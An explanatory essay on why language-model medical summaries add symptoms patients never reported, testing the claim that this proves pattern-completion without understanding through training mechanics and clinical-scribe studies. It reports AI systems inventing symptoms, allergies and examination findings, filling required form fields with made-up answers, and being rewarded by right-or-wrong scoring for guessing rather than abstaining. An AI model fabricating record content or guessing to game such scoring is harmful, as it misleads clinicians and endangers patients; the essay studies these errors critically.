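# Pattern-matching and understanding in language models: why a medical summary can contain a symptom the patient never reported

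## The added symptom and the argument drawn from it

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Hospitals and clinics use such programs to summarise consultations, scan reports and patients' charts, and some of the summaries contain symptoms that nobody reported. Suppose a patient tells a doctor about nausea and stomach pain, but the summary also lists vomiting. Critics of language models argue that because "vomiting" often follows "nausea" in medical writing, a program trained on a lot of it will tend to add the word. They conclude that the program is completing a familiar pattern of words and has no understanding of the patient those words describe.

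The vomiting example is an illustration, not a reported incident. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar consultation about burning stomach pain, in which the doctor asks about nausea and vomiting together. The patient answers, "some nausea. No vomiting though." The model's note correctly reads "nausea without emesis" (emesis is the medical word for vomiting). So a model can get this right when the patient has ruled vomiting out. In the illustration, nobody mentions vomiting, so the model has no denial to copy.

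### A fever that nobody recorded

The nearest documented case comes from a short JAMA article from January 2024, in which Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan warn about small errors in summaries that otherwise look accurate. Goodman had asked ChatGPT-4 to summarise a small sample of de-identified clinical documents. The article's example is a chest X-ray report. According to EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization*, the report gave chills and a dry cough as the reasons for the scan, and the model's summary added "fever".

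The added word "fever" could lead a doctor to diagnose pneumonia when they might not have otherwise. Clinicians carry mental outlines of how each disease typically presents, which medical educators call illness scripts. Fever, chills and a cough together are close to the standard script for pneumonia, while chills and a dry cough alone fit many other illnesses. In Healthcare Innovation's account of the case, *Researchers* (2024), the added word "completes an illness script".

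A doctor may also mistake the word "fever" for new evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor who knows about the chills and the cough puts the chance of pneumonia at 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that among patients with these two symptoms, fever is twice as common in those who have pneumonia as in those who do not. A real fever would then double the odds to 2 to 3, a chance of 40 per cent. But if the model wrote "fever" only because fever usually accompanies chills and a cough, the word adds no information about the patient, and the estimate should stay at 25 per cent. Raising it to 40 per cent would count the chills and the cough twice.

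Goodman calls such errors "less like full-blown hallucinations than mental glitches". They are plausible, which presumably makes them easy to miss. Review by a clinician is the usual safeguard, but it does not always work. Fortune (2025) reported on a British patient whose medical practice apparently failed to correct an AI tool's errors, including false diagnoses, before they entered the patient's record. Invented symptoms also appear outside researchers' experiments. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) collects feedback from physicians who had seen them in everyday use, along with made-up examination findings, dates and diagnoses.

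### What a summary is supposed to do

*The Clinicians’ Guide to Large Language Models* describes a language model as a deep learning model pretrained on large text datasets. Engineers take an enormous collection of writing, the training text, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to whatever actually comes next in each passage. The unit of prediction is the token, a common word or a fragment of a longer one. When the finished model writes a summary, its input contains an instruction and the patient's record, and at each step it computes

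p(next token | instruction, record, summary so far)

for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually from among the likelier ones, adds it to the summary and repeats the calculation. The record sits to the right of the bar, so it can affect every word. The rule for turning that record into probabilities, however, came from training on text about other people. Much of the dispute about the added symptom concerns how far each of the two was responsible for it.

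Many medical summaries now come from AI scribes. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, explains that a scribe records the conversation between patient and clinician and drafts a summary for the clinician to check. It cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or billing codes rose from 21 per cent in 2024 to 28 per cent in 2026. Some scribes may keep neither the recording nor the transcript, which makes it hard to check a disputed word against the conversation.

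A summary's source record is the conversation, transcript or chart it should report. A summary is faithful if it agrees with that record, which is different from being true. If the patient with nausea did vomit that morning but forgot to mention it, "vomiting" is true but the summary is still unfaithful. If a patient misremembers a blood test, a faithful summary repeats the wrong figure as the patient's recollection. Bahamonde (2026), a physician, makes the related point in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* that an unverified statement is not necessarily false.

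An unsupported addition is a statement that the record neither contains nor implies. Most studies call it a hallucination, but that word also covers other errors. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to output that is factually incorrect, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence. This definition concerns medicine as a whole rather than one patient's record, so a hallucination rate based on it may not reflect how often summaries add symptoms.

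The opposite error is omission, where a summary leaves out something relevant. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 simulated consultations through three commercial AI scribes. They found both kinds of error, and about a third of the notes contained at least one verified error. The researchers build evaluation software commercially, but used none of their own products in the study. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note kept the advice but dropped the diagnosis. Another note said that symptoms were affecting the patient's sleep, which nobody had mentioned. The dropped diagnosis may well be the more serious error, but the critics are interested in the invented sleep trouble because an added statement must have come from somewhere. If it did not come from the consultation, the model's training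 is the natural place to look.

### Reported, inferred and merely likely

A medical note can go beyond the patient's words without being wrong. Doctors write notes partly to interpret what they have heard, so a good note may contain a diagnosis that nobody said aloud.

The patient in Vachhani and colleagues' transcript had pain after meals, had taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months, often without food, and had a father with ulcers. The doctor ordered a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers but never said "peptic ulcer disease". The model's note gave that diagnosis, and the researchers count it as a proper inference. They compared two automatic checkers. One, told to flag any claim the transcript did not state outright, flagged the ulcer diagnosis. It also flagged "nausea without emesis" because the word "emesis" (vomiting) never occurs in the conversation. The other, told to accept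 paraphrases and reasonable clinical inferences, accepted both. The literal checker is plainly wrong about emesis. But the researchers work for a company that sells clinical documentation software, and a generous notion of inference makes such software look better, so where they draw the line deserves scrutiny. They also accept "consider GI referral if symptoms persist" because guidelines recommend it, although the doctor never mentioned referring the patient to a specialist.

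Abridge, another company in the business, gives a clearer example. A doctor and patient discuss continuing metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar, and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months. The note refers to "diabetes", a word neither of them used. The inference is usually sound but not certain, because doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome.

Unlike "diabetes", which is supported by a treatment this patient is receiving and a test this patient needs, "vomiting" is supported only by the experience of other patients, many of whom vomit when they feel sick. High probability does not replace evidence from this patient. An adult patient has almost certainly had a cold at some time, but if nobody mentioned colds, a "history of colds" in the note is still made up.

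Where a statement appears in the note also matters. Clinicians commonly divide a note into four parts: what the patient reports, what the clinician observes, what the clinician concludes, and the plan. A clinician can list an ulcer under the conclusions even if nobody mentioned one, because it can be inferred from the other findings. But listing "vomiting" in the first part means that the patient reported it, and medical knowledge cannot establish what the patient said.

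A detail that is only likely can appear beside correct ones with nothing to distinguish it. The note that got the nausea right also gives the patient "a 15 pack-year history" of smoking. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year. The patient had said only that he smoked for about fifteen years, so the figure assumes a pack a day. He may have smoked that much, but the transcript doesn't show whether he did, and a doctor who used the figure to judge his disease risk would be relying on a guess.

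Adding a word like "likely" does not fix an unsupported statement. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) describes a consultation in which a patient has a cough and the doctor diagnoses diabetes insipidus, a disorder of the body's water balance. The model wrote that the cough was "likely a secondary symptom" of the underlying condition, although the doctor had not connected the two. A clinician who read that sentence might pay less attention to the cough and miss a separate respiratory illness.

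### The argument, step by step

The critics' case usually appears in a sentence or two. *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine* describes language models as predicting the next word from statistical correlations, and as doing so "without a genuine understanding of meaning or context"; the article goes on to trace plausible but inaccurate output to this narrow focus on generating text. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system that let hundreds of its clinicians experiment with the model GPT-4, applies the thought to summaries directly: AI programs "work based on probabilities instead of actually thinking", and so may summarise inaccurately. With the steps written out for the patient with nausea, the argument is this:

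1. A language model learns from its training text which words go together.
2. That learning, and not the record, produced the added symptom.
3. A system that understood the case would not have added the symptom.
4. So the model did not understand the case.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, but it leaves open whether a model learns only word associations. To predict the next word of a clinical note well, a model must also keep track of what the patient denied. A model that had learned only that "nausea" and "vomiting" often occur together would probably have made a mistake on "No vomiting though", where the two words appear almost next to each other.

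Premise 2 is a claim about causes, and the finished note doesn't show what caused an error. A model that relied on familiar associations would be expected to add "fever" and "vomiting", but wrong words can get in other ways. Fox and colleagues found a note in which ibuprofen had become nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, and another in which the skin cream Cetraben had become cetirizine, an antihistamine. The product at fault worked from audio, and to medically minded readers these errors look at least as much like misheard names as familiar pairings. Other additions have no obvious association with anything. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reported on a patient who had agreed to AI transcription and then found invented drug use in a medical letter. The premise may hold for "vomiting" but not for the mushrooms, so it has to be shown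 for each kind of error.

The argument has some general support. Kim and colleagues attribute medical hallucinations to training that favours likely tokens over accurate ones, which is close to what the critics say. But physicians in the same study attributed 64 to 72 per cent of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than to gaps in knowledge. The tests covered medical reasoning and the retrieval of biomedical information, so they bear only indirectly on why a summary of one conversation would include a symptom the patient never reported.

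The conclusion follows from just premise 3 and the fact that the model added a symptom. Premises 1 and 2 play no part in the deduction, but are included because premise 3 is hard to believe without them. A tired doctor who understands a patient might write "nausea and vomiting" out of habit, and few would conclude that the doctor had not grasped the case. The critic has to reply that the model's error, unlike the doctor's, results from the system working as it normally does. A fairer version of premise 3 would be that a system which understood the case would not let what is usual in other patients replace what this patient said.

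That version is easier to defend, but it depends on premise 2 and on what "understood" means. If understanding a case requires never lapsing into the usual phrase, premise 2 is true, but many doctors don't understand their cases either. If understanding allows for an occasional lapse, one added symptom is evidence against it but not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often a system without understanding would make the error than a system with it.

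### Two conclusions of very different size

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that this model did not understand this case. The model might handle the next patient without error. It might even have handled the rest of this case properly, with the right diagnosis and a sensible plan, and got only a single word wrong.

Critics often draw a much broader conclusion, that such models understand nothing and that everything they write, right or wrong, is pattern completion. A single error cannot establish this without the further premise that the process behind the added symptom also produces every correct summary and never amounts to understanding. *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine* argues roughly this way, starting from how the models work in general and treating the errors as a consequence. It also discusses a paper by Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who prefer the word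 "bullshit" to "hallucination", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk produced without regard for accuracy. Such talk can be true by luck. On this view, the added symptom is only an illustration, and the case against understanding would stand even if no summary had ever contained a mistake.

The correct notes then need explaining too. A defender of the models can point to "nausea without emesis", where the model followed the patient's facts despite the strong verbal habit of pairing nausea with vomiting. The critic can answer that turning "no vomiting" into "without emesis" is also a common rewording, the kind of thing a pattern-completer does best. Both explanations fit that sentence, but they would lead us to expect different notes if the patient had mentioned nausea and said nothing about vomiting. Habit would then favour adding vomiting, though nothing in the record would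 support it.

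## How word associations become an added symptom

### What training rewards

We can test premise 1 of the critics' argument, that a language model learns from its training text which words go together, by looking at how training corrects the model. After each prediction, a training program calculates a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If "vomiting" follows "nausea and" in a note and the model gave it a probability of 40 per cent, the penalty is 0.92. At 60 per cent, it would be 0.51. The program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have lowered the penalty.

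OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nothing in this process labels statements as true or false. The model gets only examples of fluent writing. A clinical note in the training text usually appears without the consultation it records, so "vomiting" counts as the right prediction whenever a doctor wrote it next. The model therefore gets little practice at this stage in checking the word against what a patient said.

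Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training text contains 1,000 notes that mention nausea, and that 620 of them also mention vomiting. To keep things simple, assume that all 620 report it and none deny it. If the model has only the nausea to go on and always gives vomiting a probability q, its average penalty is

−0.62 ln(q) − 0.38 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.62, where it comes to 0.66. A model that put vomiting at 99 per cent would do much worse, at 1.76, because the 380 notes without vomiting would cost it so much. Training therefore pushes the probability towards the frequency in the text. Statisticians call a predictor calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies in this way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare it to a weather forecaster: of the days given a 62 per cent chance of rain, about 62 per cent should turn out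 wet.

If a doctor knows only that a patient feels sick, 62 per cent may be a fair estimate of the chance that the patient has vomited. But anyone can find out for certain whether the record mentions vomiting by reading it, and it doesn't. If a model wrote "vomiting" in 62 per cent of its summaries of records that mention nausea but not vomiting, it would exactly match the rate in the training notes, yet every summary containing the word would be unfaithful to the record.

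Even as an estimate of the chance that the patient vomited, 62 per cent is probably too high. Doctors tend to ask nauseated patients about vomiting, and patients tend to bring it up, so if neither mentions it, that is some evidence that it didn't happen.

### More than a table of word pairs

A crude way to predict text is to count which words follow which. Trigram models, which dominated the field in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. Kalai and colleagues show the limits of this with the sentence "She lost it and was completely out of", which should end in "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He", which should end in "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it must give both sentences the same probabilities, and if the two are equally common, it will get at least half of the endings wrong. Similarly, a trigram model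 writing medical summaries would give the same probabilities for the word after "nausea and" for every patient, whatever was in the record.

Extending the table to longer contexts doesn't help much. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word contexts but about 10^47 ten-word ones, so almost any ten words from a new consultation would be missing from the table.

Current language models use a design called the transformer, which has no such table. It turns each token into a list of numbers and then, layer by layer, updates each list with information from earlier tokens. The network calculates how much each earlier token contributes afresh for each text. So when the model chooses the word after "nausea", the phrase "No vomiting though" can have a large effect even if it occurred two thousand words earlier. Training favours connections like this because they lower the penalty. Premise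 1 is therefore false if it means that a model learns only which words tend to appear together.

A transformer still resembles the table in that it produces probabilities for the next token, which training has fitted to what people usually write. If nothing in the record bears on vomiting, one of the few things left to guide the prediction is which words usually appear with "nausea". A transformer can also learn that good summaries leave out what their source does not mention. Whether it adds the symptom depends on which of these two patterns has more influence at that point.

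Critics often blame next-word prediction itself. Kalai and colleagues think this is a mistake. They argue that, statistically, producing text one word at a time matters no more for a model than it does for a human speaker, who also produces one word at a time. On their account the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, and their proof covers any model fitted that way. It treats the model as a judge, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than some threshold probability. They then show that

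error rate when writing ≳ 2 × error rate when judging

where the sign means "at least roughly". Nobody can judge well where the facts follow no pattern. Most people's birthdays are like this: if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from this first round of training should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper, had already argued that good predictors of text should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions.

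Whether a particular patient vomited this morning is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday, that a model can't work out from general medical writing. But unlike a model asked for an obscure birthday, a model writing a summary has the whole record in its input and can, in principle, leave out whatever isn't there. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that summaries must contain invented symptoms. OpenAI also doesn't regard hallucinations as inevitable, since a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

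### The pull of the record

A toy calculation helps here. Treat the point after "nausea" as a choice between adding "vomiting" and leaving it out. Let a stand for the pull of association towards the word, and c for the pull of the record against it. The probability of adding the word is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − c))

When a and c are equal, p is 50 per cent, and each further point in favour of a multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A transformer gives every candidate token a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the same exponential rule, so a choice between two candidates takes exactly this form. The split of the score difference into a and c is invented, and neither need correspond to anything inside a real network.

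If a is 2 and the record has no pull, p is 88 per cent, which is higher than the 62 per cent above but might suit the stock phrase "nausea and ...". With the same a, p is 1.8 per cent if c is 6 and 11.9 per cent if c is 4. Weakening the record's pull by a third therefore makes the added symptom more than six times as likely, so the same learned association can be harmless in one summary and produce an added symptom in another. Evidence that a model learned the association is not enough to show that the association determined the word. That requires experiments that vary either the association or the record's pull while holding the other fixed.

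Whether a word with a probability of 11.9 per cent appears in the summary depends on how the program chooses. If it always picks the most likely option, it will never add vomiting. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, it will add vomiting to about one summary in eight. Engineers control this with a setting called temperature, which divides the scores before the program converts them into probabilities. Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) used a temperature of 0.25 in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, a study of clinical note-writing from the health company Optum. At that setting, the gap of 2 between a and c becomes a gap of 8, and the chance of adding the word drops to 0.03 per cent.

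But a low temperature helps only while the record has more influence than the word association. Once a is larger than c, the most likely word is the wrong one, and a program that always picks the most likely word will write it every time.

The error can also start before the word "vomiting", when the model writes "and" after "nausea" instead of ending the sentence. The sentence then needs another noun. "Stomach pain" would be faithful, but "vomiting" is the familiar ending. If the model writes "vomiting", the word becomes part of the text from which it predicts everything that follows, so it may go on to add how long the vomiting lasted, a warning about dehydration or a drug to stop it. Kalai and colleagues mention such "snowballing" among the causes that other researchers have proposed. The added details can be harder to catch than a single stray word because they are consistent with one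 another.

A model also has many chances to invent a symptom in a single note. Suppose a note has 12 places where a symptom might appear, and the model has a 0.5 per cent chance of inventing one at each. The chance that the note contains no invented symptom is 0.995^12, or 94.2 per cent, so about 6 per cent of notes, or one in 17, would contain at least one.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If they cluster in short or muffled consultations, they affect fewer notes, with more additions in each. In the extreme case where they all occur together, only 0.5 per cent of notes contain any. At the earlier rate of 11.9 per cent, twelve chances would put an addition into 78 per cent of notes, so if errors on that scale are rare in practice, the record must usually influence the summary much more strongly than in that example.

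### A patient who denies vomiting

The case is different when the patient says "no vomiting", because the record then contains a statement about vomiting to summarize. The model can write "vomiting", write "no vomiting", or leave it out.

In an invented example where nobody has mentioned vomiting, "vomiting" has a score of 2, "no vomiting" has 1, and leaving vomiting out has 4. The exponential rule turns these scores into probabilities of 11, 4 and 84 per cent. If the patient then denies vomiting, and this raises only the score of "no vomiting", from 1 to 7, the probability of "no vomiting" rises to 95 per cent and that of "vomiting" falls to 0.6 per cent. The model is now far less likely to invent the symptom, although the association between nausea and vomiting is just as strong as before.

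When a patient denies a symptom, the model may record it as present. If the patient reports no vomiting, the word "vomiting" is still in the transcript, and only the "no" before it marks the symptom as absent. The opposite error also happens. Fox and colleagues describe a patient who reported inflamed knees and whose examination found swelling and redness, but the scribe's note recorded both as denied. They verified 16 findings of this sort, but from only four consultations. Clinical notes often list symptoms that patients don't have, so learned patterns may well favour a denial in some places and a symptom in others.

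The 4 per cent in the silent case is also an unsupported addition. If nobody asked about vomiting, "denies vomiting" records an answer the patient never gave. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician praised a scribe for turning the question "could you hear any voices" into "denied auditory hallucinations". That paraphrase is fair, but the researchers warn that such a line may imply that the clinician assessed a symptom when nobody asked about it.

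Studies do not always count these lines as errors. Fatehi and colleagues sort unsupported statements into four categories and treat "pertinent negatives" (statements that a relevant symptom is absent) as an ordinary documentation convention. They exclude these statements from the score they use to accept or reject a note. Doctors do write this way, but a colleague who reads that a patient with a tight chest "denies breathlessness" will assume that someone asked, and may not ask again.

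### Forms that demand an answer

Many notes are forms with headings for associated symptoms, examination findings and allergies. An empty heading can lead the model to add a symptom it could otherwise have left out.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested whether the format of an answer can by itself lead a model to invent information. He asked 13 models how people had reacted, but gave them material that could not answer the question, such as a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies but none of the replies' text. He changed only the format of the answer. In free prose, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2 per cent of trials. When it had to fill in a form with a required field for sentiment, it invented one in all 40 trials. When the form also allowed "insufficient evidence", it never invented one.

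A second set of trials comes closer to a medical record. The input was a customer-support ticket with plenty of background information, but the transcript did not include the call itself. GPT-5.5 still filled the required sentiment field, which allowed only a fixed list of answers, in all 20 trials, for instance by describing the customer as "frustrated". In the field for a representative quotation, which had room for an explanation, it wrote that no quotation was available.

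This weakens the critics' inference. If GPT-5.5 could not detect that the replies were missing, it should have invented a reaction in prose too, but it almost never did. The model may therefore have detected the gap even when it invented an entry on a form, and the error may come from a conflict between leaving out what isn't known and completing the form.

That explanation doesn't fit every model. All nine of the smaller, openly available models still invented reactions in at least 60 per cent of trials when the form allowed an honest answer, and most had also invented them in prose. Other models refused to fill in the form, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused in all 40 social-media trials and explained in prose why it could not fill the fields honestly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented the crowd's reaction in 90 per cent of trials but never the customer's, so its behaviour with one kind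 of form did not predict its behaviour with another. Usman is an independent researcher working alone, and none of his material was medical. He also designed the strictest form so that no honest answer would fit, whereas a clinical template usually has room for "not discussed".

Fox and colleagues ran one clinical-note product with two templates and found almost the same number of errors per note, 0.447 and 0.461, which suggests that the choice of template matters little. But they did not test the product without a template, and the figures cover errors of every kind, including omissions. Fatehi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write notes under the standard four headings, and it explicitly marked where information was missing from the transcript. Headings therefore need not lead a model to invent information if it has an accepted way to leave something blank.

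### Gaps in the record

A form causes the most errors where the record has nothing to fill it. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise 100 notes from a San Francisco emergency department. They instructed the model to include only what was in the note and set the temperature to 0, so it chose the most likely token at each step. The model still added information. The largest group, 15 additions, came from places where the hospital had removed words to protect patients' identities. In one summary, the model filled such a gap with "headache".

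Randomness in word choice can hardly explain these errors, because there is almost none at temperature 0. The model scored the invented text highest at those points, despite an explicit instruction not to invent any. In the most serious case, it filled a gap with a diagnosis of vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", for a patient who had a migraine.

The notes were redacted for research, so a doctor using the same model on a complete note would not have these particular gaps. But the model also invented outpatient appointments (11 cases) and advice about when to return to hospital (7 cases), both of which discharge summaries usually contain. Only one addition was an invented symptom, so the study provides more evidence about gap-filling in general than about the addition of "vomiting".

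In a live consultation, a word that the microphone missed is the equivalent of a redaction. Fox and colleagues found a chest-pain consultation in which the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Most people are not allergic to aspirin, but medical writing associates the word with both chest pain and allergies, so the error may reflect which words belong to the topic rather than what is usually true of patients. In another case, the patient's name was inaudible and the note called them "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug, though mishearing seems at least as likely as word association to explain that error.

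Two of the three products also wrote up physical examinations after telephone calls. On one call, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient but could not. The note still had a physical-examination heading with a description of the rash under it, even though there were no examination findings to report and the clinician's statement should have kept the section empty. Fox and colleagues caution that they did not count how often the products flagged an unknown instead of filling it in, so these cases show that the error happens but not how often.

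Dhruv Khullar, a physician and New Yorker writer whom Tradeoffs interviewed in *Should I Trust AI to Diagnose Me* (2025), saw how much the record can matter when he tried CaBot. Researchers at Harvard had built the system on OpenAI's o3 model to solve and present difficult diagnostic cases, and it correctly solved about 60 per cent of several hundred recent cases. In his September 2025 New Yorker article, Khullar describes giving it a loose account of a real patient: a bike ride, dinner, abdominal pain, vomiting and two visits to emergency departments.

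CaBot produced a polished presentation full of invented laboratory values, vital signs and examination findings. It described the sound of liquid sloshing in the patient's abdomen and reported a CT scan showing a bloated stomach. It diagnosed a twisted stomach, but the patient had had a twisted bowel. The invented findings all fitted the wrong diagnosis. This is what we would expect if each one had helped make the next more likely, but we can't tell from the finished slides in what order CaBot arrived at them.

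Khullar then gave CaBot the doctors' formal summary of the second emergency visit. This time it apparently made nothing up. It used the patient's actual blood results and diagnosed an obstruction of the small intestine, possibly caused by a twist. The problem was in the large intestine, but the next step, surgery, would have been much the same.

Khullar guesses that the formal summary worked better because it contained more data, already sorted by importance. A simpler explanation is that a case presentation normally includes vital signs and test results, and CaBot had real ones to use the second time. One patient and two attempts are too few to tell which explanation is right, and CaBot's task was to present a diagnosis rather than to summarise faithfully. But it was the same system both times, so its ability to work from a patient's real findings did not stop it from inventing findings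 when they were missing.

### Why a guess can beat a blank

After the first round of training, developers train a model further to make it useful and to reduce its errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages them from leaving gaps. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses and no chance if it admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty.

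They propose stating a confidence threshold t and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Apply this to the invented 62 per cent, and suppose that the test asks whether the patient vomited. Under ordinary scoring, "yes" is worth 0.62 points on average and a blank is worth nothing. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer costs 3 points, "yes" is worth −0.52, and the blank wins. If the test asks instead whether the record mentions vomiting, "yes" is simply wrong and no scoring rule makes it a good bet. So the incentive produces added symptoms only if a model carries over to summaries a habit it acquired by answering questions of fact.

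When models are ranked by correct answers alone, one can rank above another that makes almost two-thirds fewer errors. OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model got 24 per cent of the questions right and 75 per cent wrong on a test of short factual questions, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini ranks lower because it got 22 per cent right, although it got only 26 per cent wrong and declined to answer 52 per cent.

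Telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers helps, but not enough. In a follow-up in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) included the scoring rule in each question and tested four leading models from late 2025. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. But when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four ended up with negative scores, which was worse than if they had declined every question.

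It is unclear how much of this applies to medical notes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but don't separate the two empirically. Training experiments provide some direct evidence that the reward for guessing contributes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" can significantly reduce incorrect answers.

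Fatehi and colleagues accept a note if it covers at least 90 per cent of the key clinical facts, if at least 90 per cent of its claims pass the accuracy check, and if it meets two further conditions, including that it contains no critical invention. A note with 20 claims, one of them a mild invented symptom, would score 95 per cent for accuracy and could pass. Their system sends a failed note back for revision with a list of missing facts and unsupported claims. Critical inventions by the smaller of their two models fell from 26 to 6 over the rounds of revision, presumably because the feedback listed unsupported claims, although listing missing facts might also push a model to fill gaps.

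A reward for guessing can explain why a model writes something where it should have written nothing, but not why it writes "vomiting" rather than "hiccups". To explain the choice of word, the critics still need the association between nausea and vomiting that the model learned from other patients' notes.

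## Whether learned associations cause the additions

Premise 2 of the critics' argument is that the model's training, not the record, produced the added symptom. The symptom's plausibility isn't enough to show this, because most of the rival explanations would also account for a plausible symptom.

### Other ways a symptom can get into a note

The explanations differ in what the added symptom should look like and in what should make it disappear.

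| Explanation | What the added symptom should look like | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard audio | It sounds like something somebody said | A correct typed transcript |
| Text from elsewhere in the chart | It matches an older entry for the same patient | Giving the model only today's consultation |
| Legitimate medical inference | A clinician with the same record would conclude it too | Nothing, since it isn't an error |
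| An instruction to fill every field | It sits in a required field | Allowing "not discussed" as an answer |
| Learned association | It usually accompanies what the patient did report | Weakening the association in the training text |

Mishearing is possible only when a system works from audio. *For the record*, a review of voice software in dentistry and wider healthcare, separates transcription, which should reproduce what people said, from drafting the note, which requires judgement about what is relevant. Learned associations can also contribute to mishearing, because speech-recognition software tends to produce familiar phrases when the sound is unclear. It could transcribe a muffled phrase after "nausea and" as "vomiting" before the language model has written anything.

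An old chart entry would best explain an odd addition. If a note about stomach pain mentions a shoulder operation, the model more likely found the operation in the chart than guessed it. But some scribes work only from the conversation. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-week trial at an Australian hospital service where clinicians had to add history they had looked up beforehand, because nobody had said it aloud. Such a scribe can't carry over an old symptom unless someone mentions it.

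Legitimate inference may account for a large share of apparent additions. *Beyond Literal Summarization* reports average hallucination rates on 100 consultation transcripts of 35.2 per cent from a literal checker, 9.1 per cent from a checker that allowed reasonable inferences, and 10.4 per cent from human annotators. If the annotators were right, roughly seven in ten of the statements flagged by the literal checker were acceptable. But the similar averages don't show that the annotators and the second checker flagged the same statements. The second checker is also least reliable for symptoms, because it accepts whatever a trained clinician would reasonably infer, and some clinicians might infer vomiting from nausea.

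Required fields, which Usman tested, may well work together with association, with the form creating the gap and association choosing the word.

The fever that ChatGPT-4 added to a chest X-ray summary is a useful case to check against the table. The model worked from a written report, so mishearing can't explain the error. The summary listed the fever among the reasons for the scan, and a reader can't infer from chills and a cough what else the referring doctor wrote. If the model had no other part of the chart and no form to complete, a learned association is the best explanation left. But this is an argument by elimination from one error, and it would be stronger if the association explanation had passed some tests of its own.

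If learned associations cause the additions, tests should show that the added symptom tends to be one that usually accompanies what the patient reported. Additions should also become more common as the association gets stronger, and they should persist when the record omits the symptom or even contradicts it.

A symptom's "usual companion" appears much more often in notes that mention the symptom than in notes overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vomiting appears in 62 per cent of notes that mention nausea but in only 10 per cent of all notes, while fatigue appears in 30 per cent of the nausea notes and 25 per cent of all notes. Vomiting is then 6.2 times as common in the nausea notes as in all notes, and fatigue only 1.2 times. A model that simply added common symptoms would add fatigue to all sorts of summaries, while one that relied on association would add vomiting mainly to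 summaries that mention nausea.

### Surfboards on beaches

When a program adds an object that often appears with the ones in a photograph, the error is easy to check because anyone can look at the picture. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tested a range of programs that write one-sentence captions. People had already marked 80 kinds of object in the photographs. The researchers counted a caption as wrong if it named one of these objects and neither the markings nor the human-written captions included it. Depending on the program, between 7.4 and 17.7 per cent of captions named an object that wasn't there.

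The invented objects mostly suited the scene. The programs mentioned surfboards on beaches, sinks in kitchens and laptops beside cats. Learned associations would produce such pairs, but Rohrbach and colleagues offer them only as examples and don't compare them with how often each object would turn up by chance. Almost every program invented dining tables more often than any other object, which might only mean that tables are common.

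To test the cause, the researchers trained two extra predictors, one that was given only the photograph and one that was given only the words of the caption so far. A program had written "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a picture with no fork in it. The photograph-only predictor suggested a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the words-only predictor suggested a fork, a spoon or a bowl. The fork therefore seems to have come from the wording and not from a misread picture.

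The researchers then tested versions of one captioning program with different parts removed. When they removed the detailed image features that record what is where, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 14.2 to 25.7 per cent. Across the versions, those that invented more objects also made errors closer to those of the words-only predictor. All the versions had learned from the same captions, so the associations were unchanged. Reducing the image's influence produced more errors of the kind those associations would predict.

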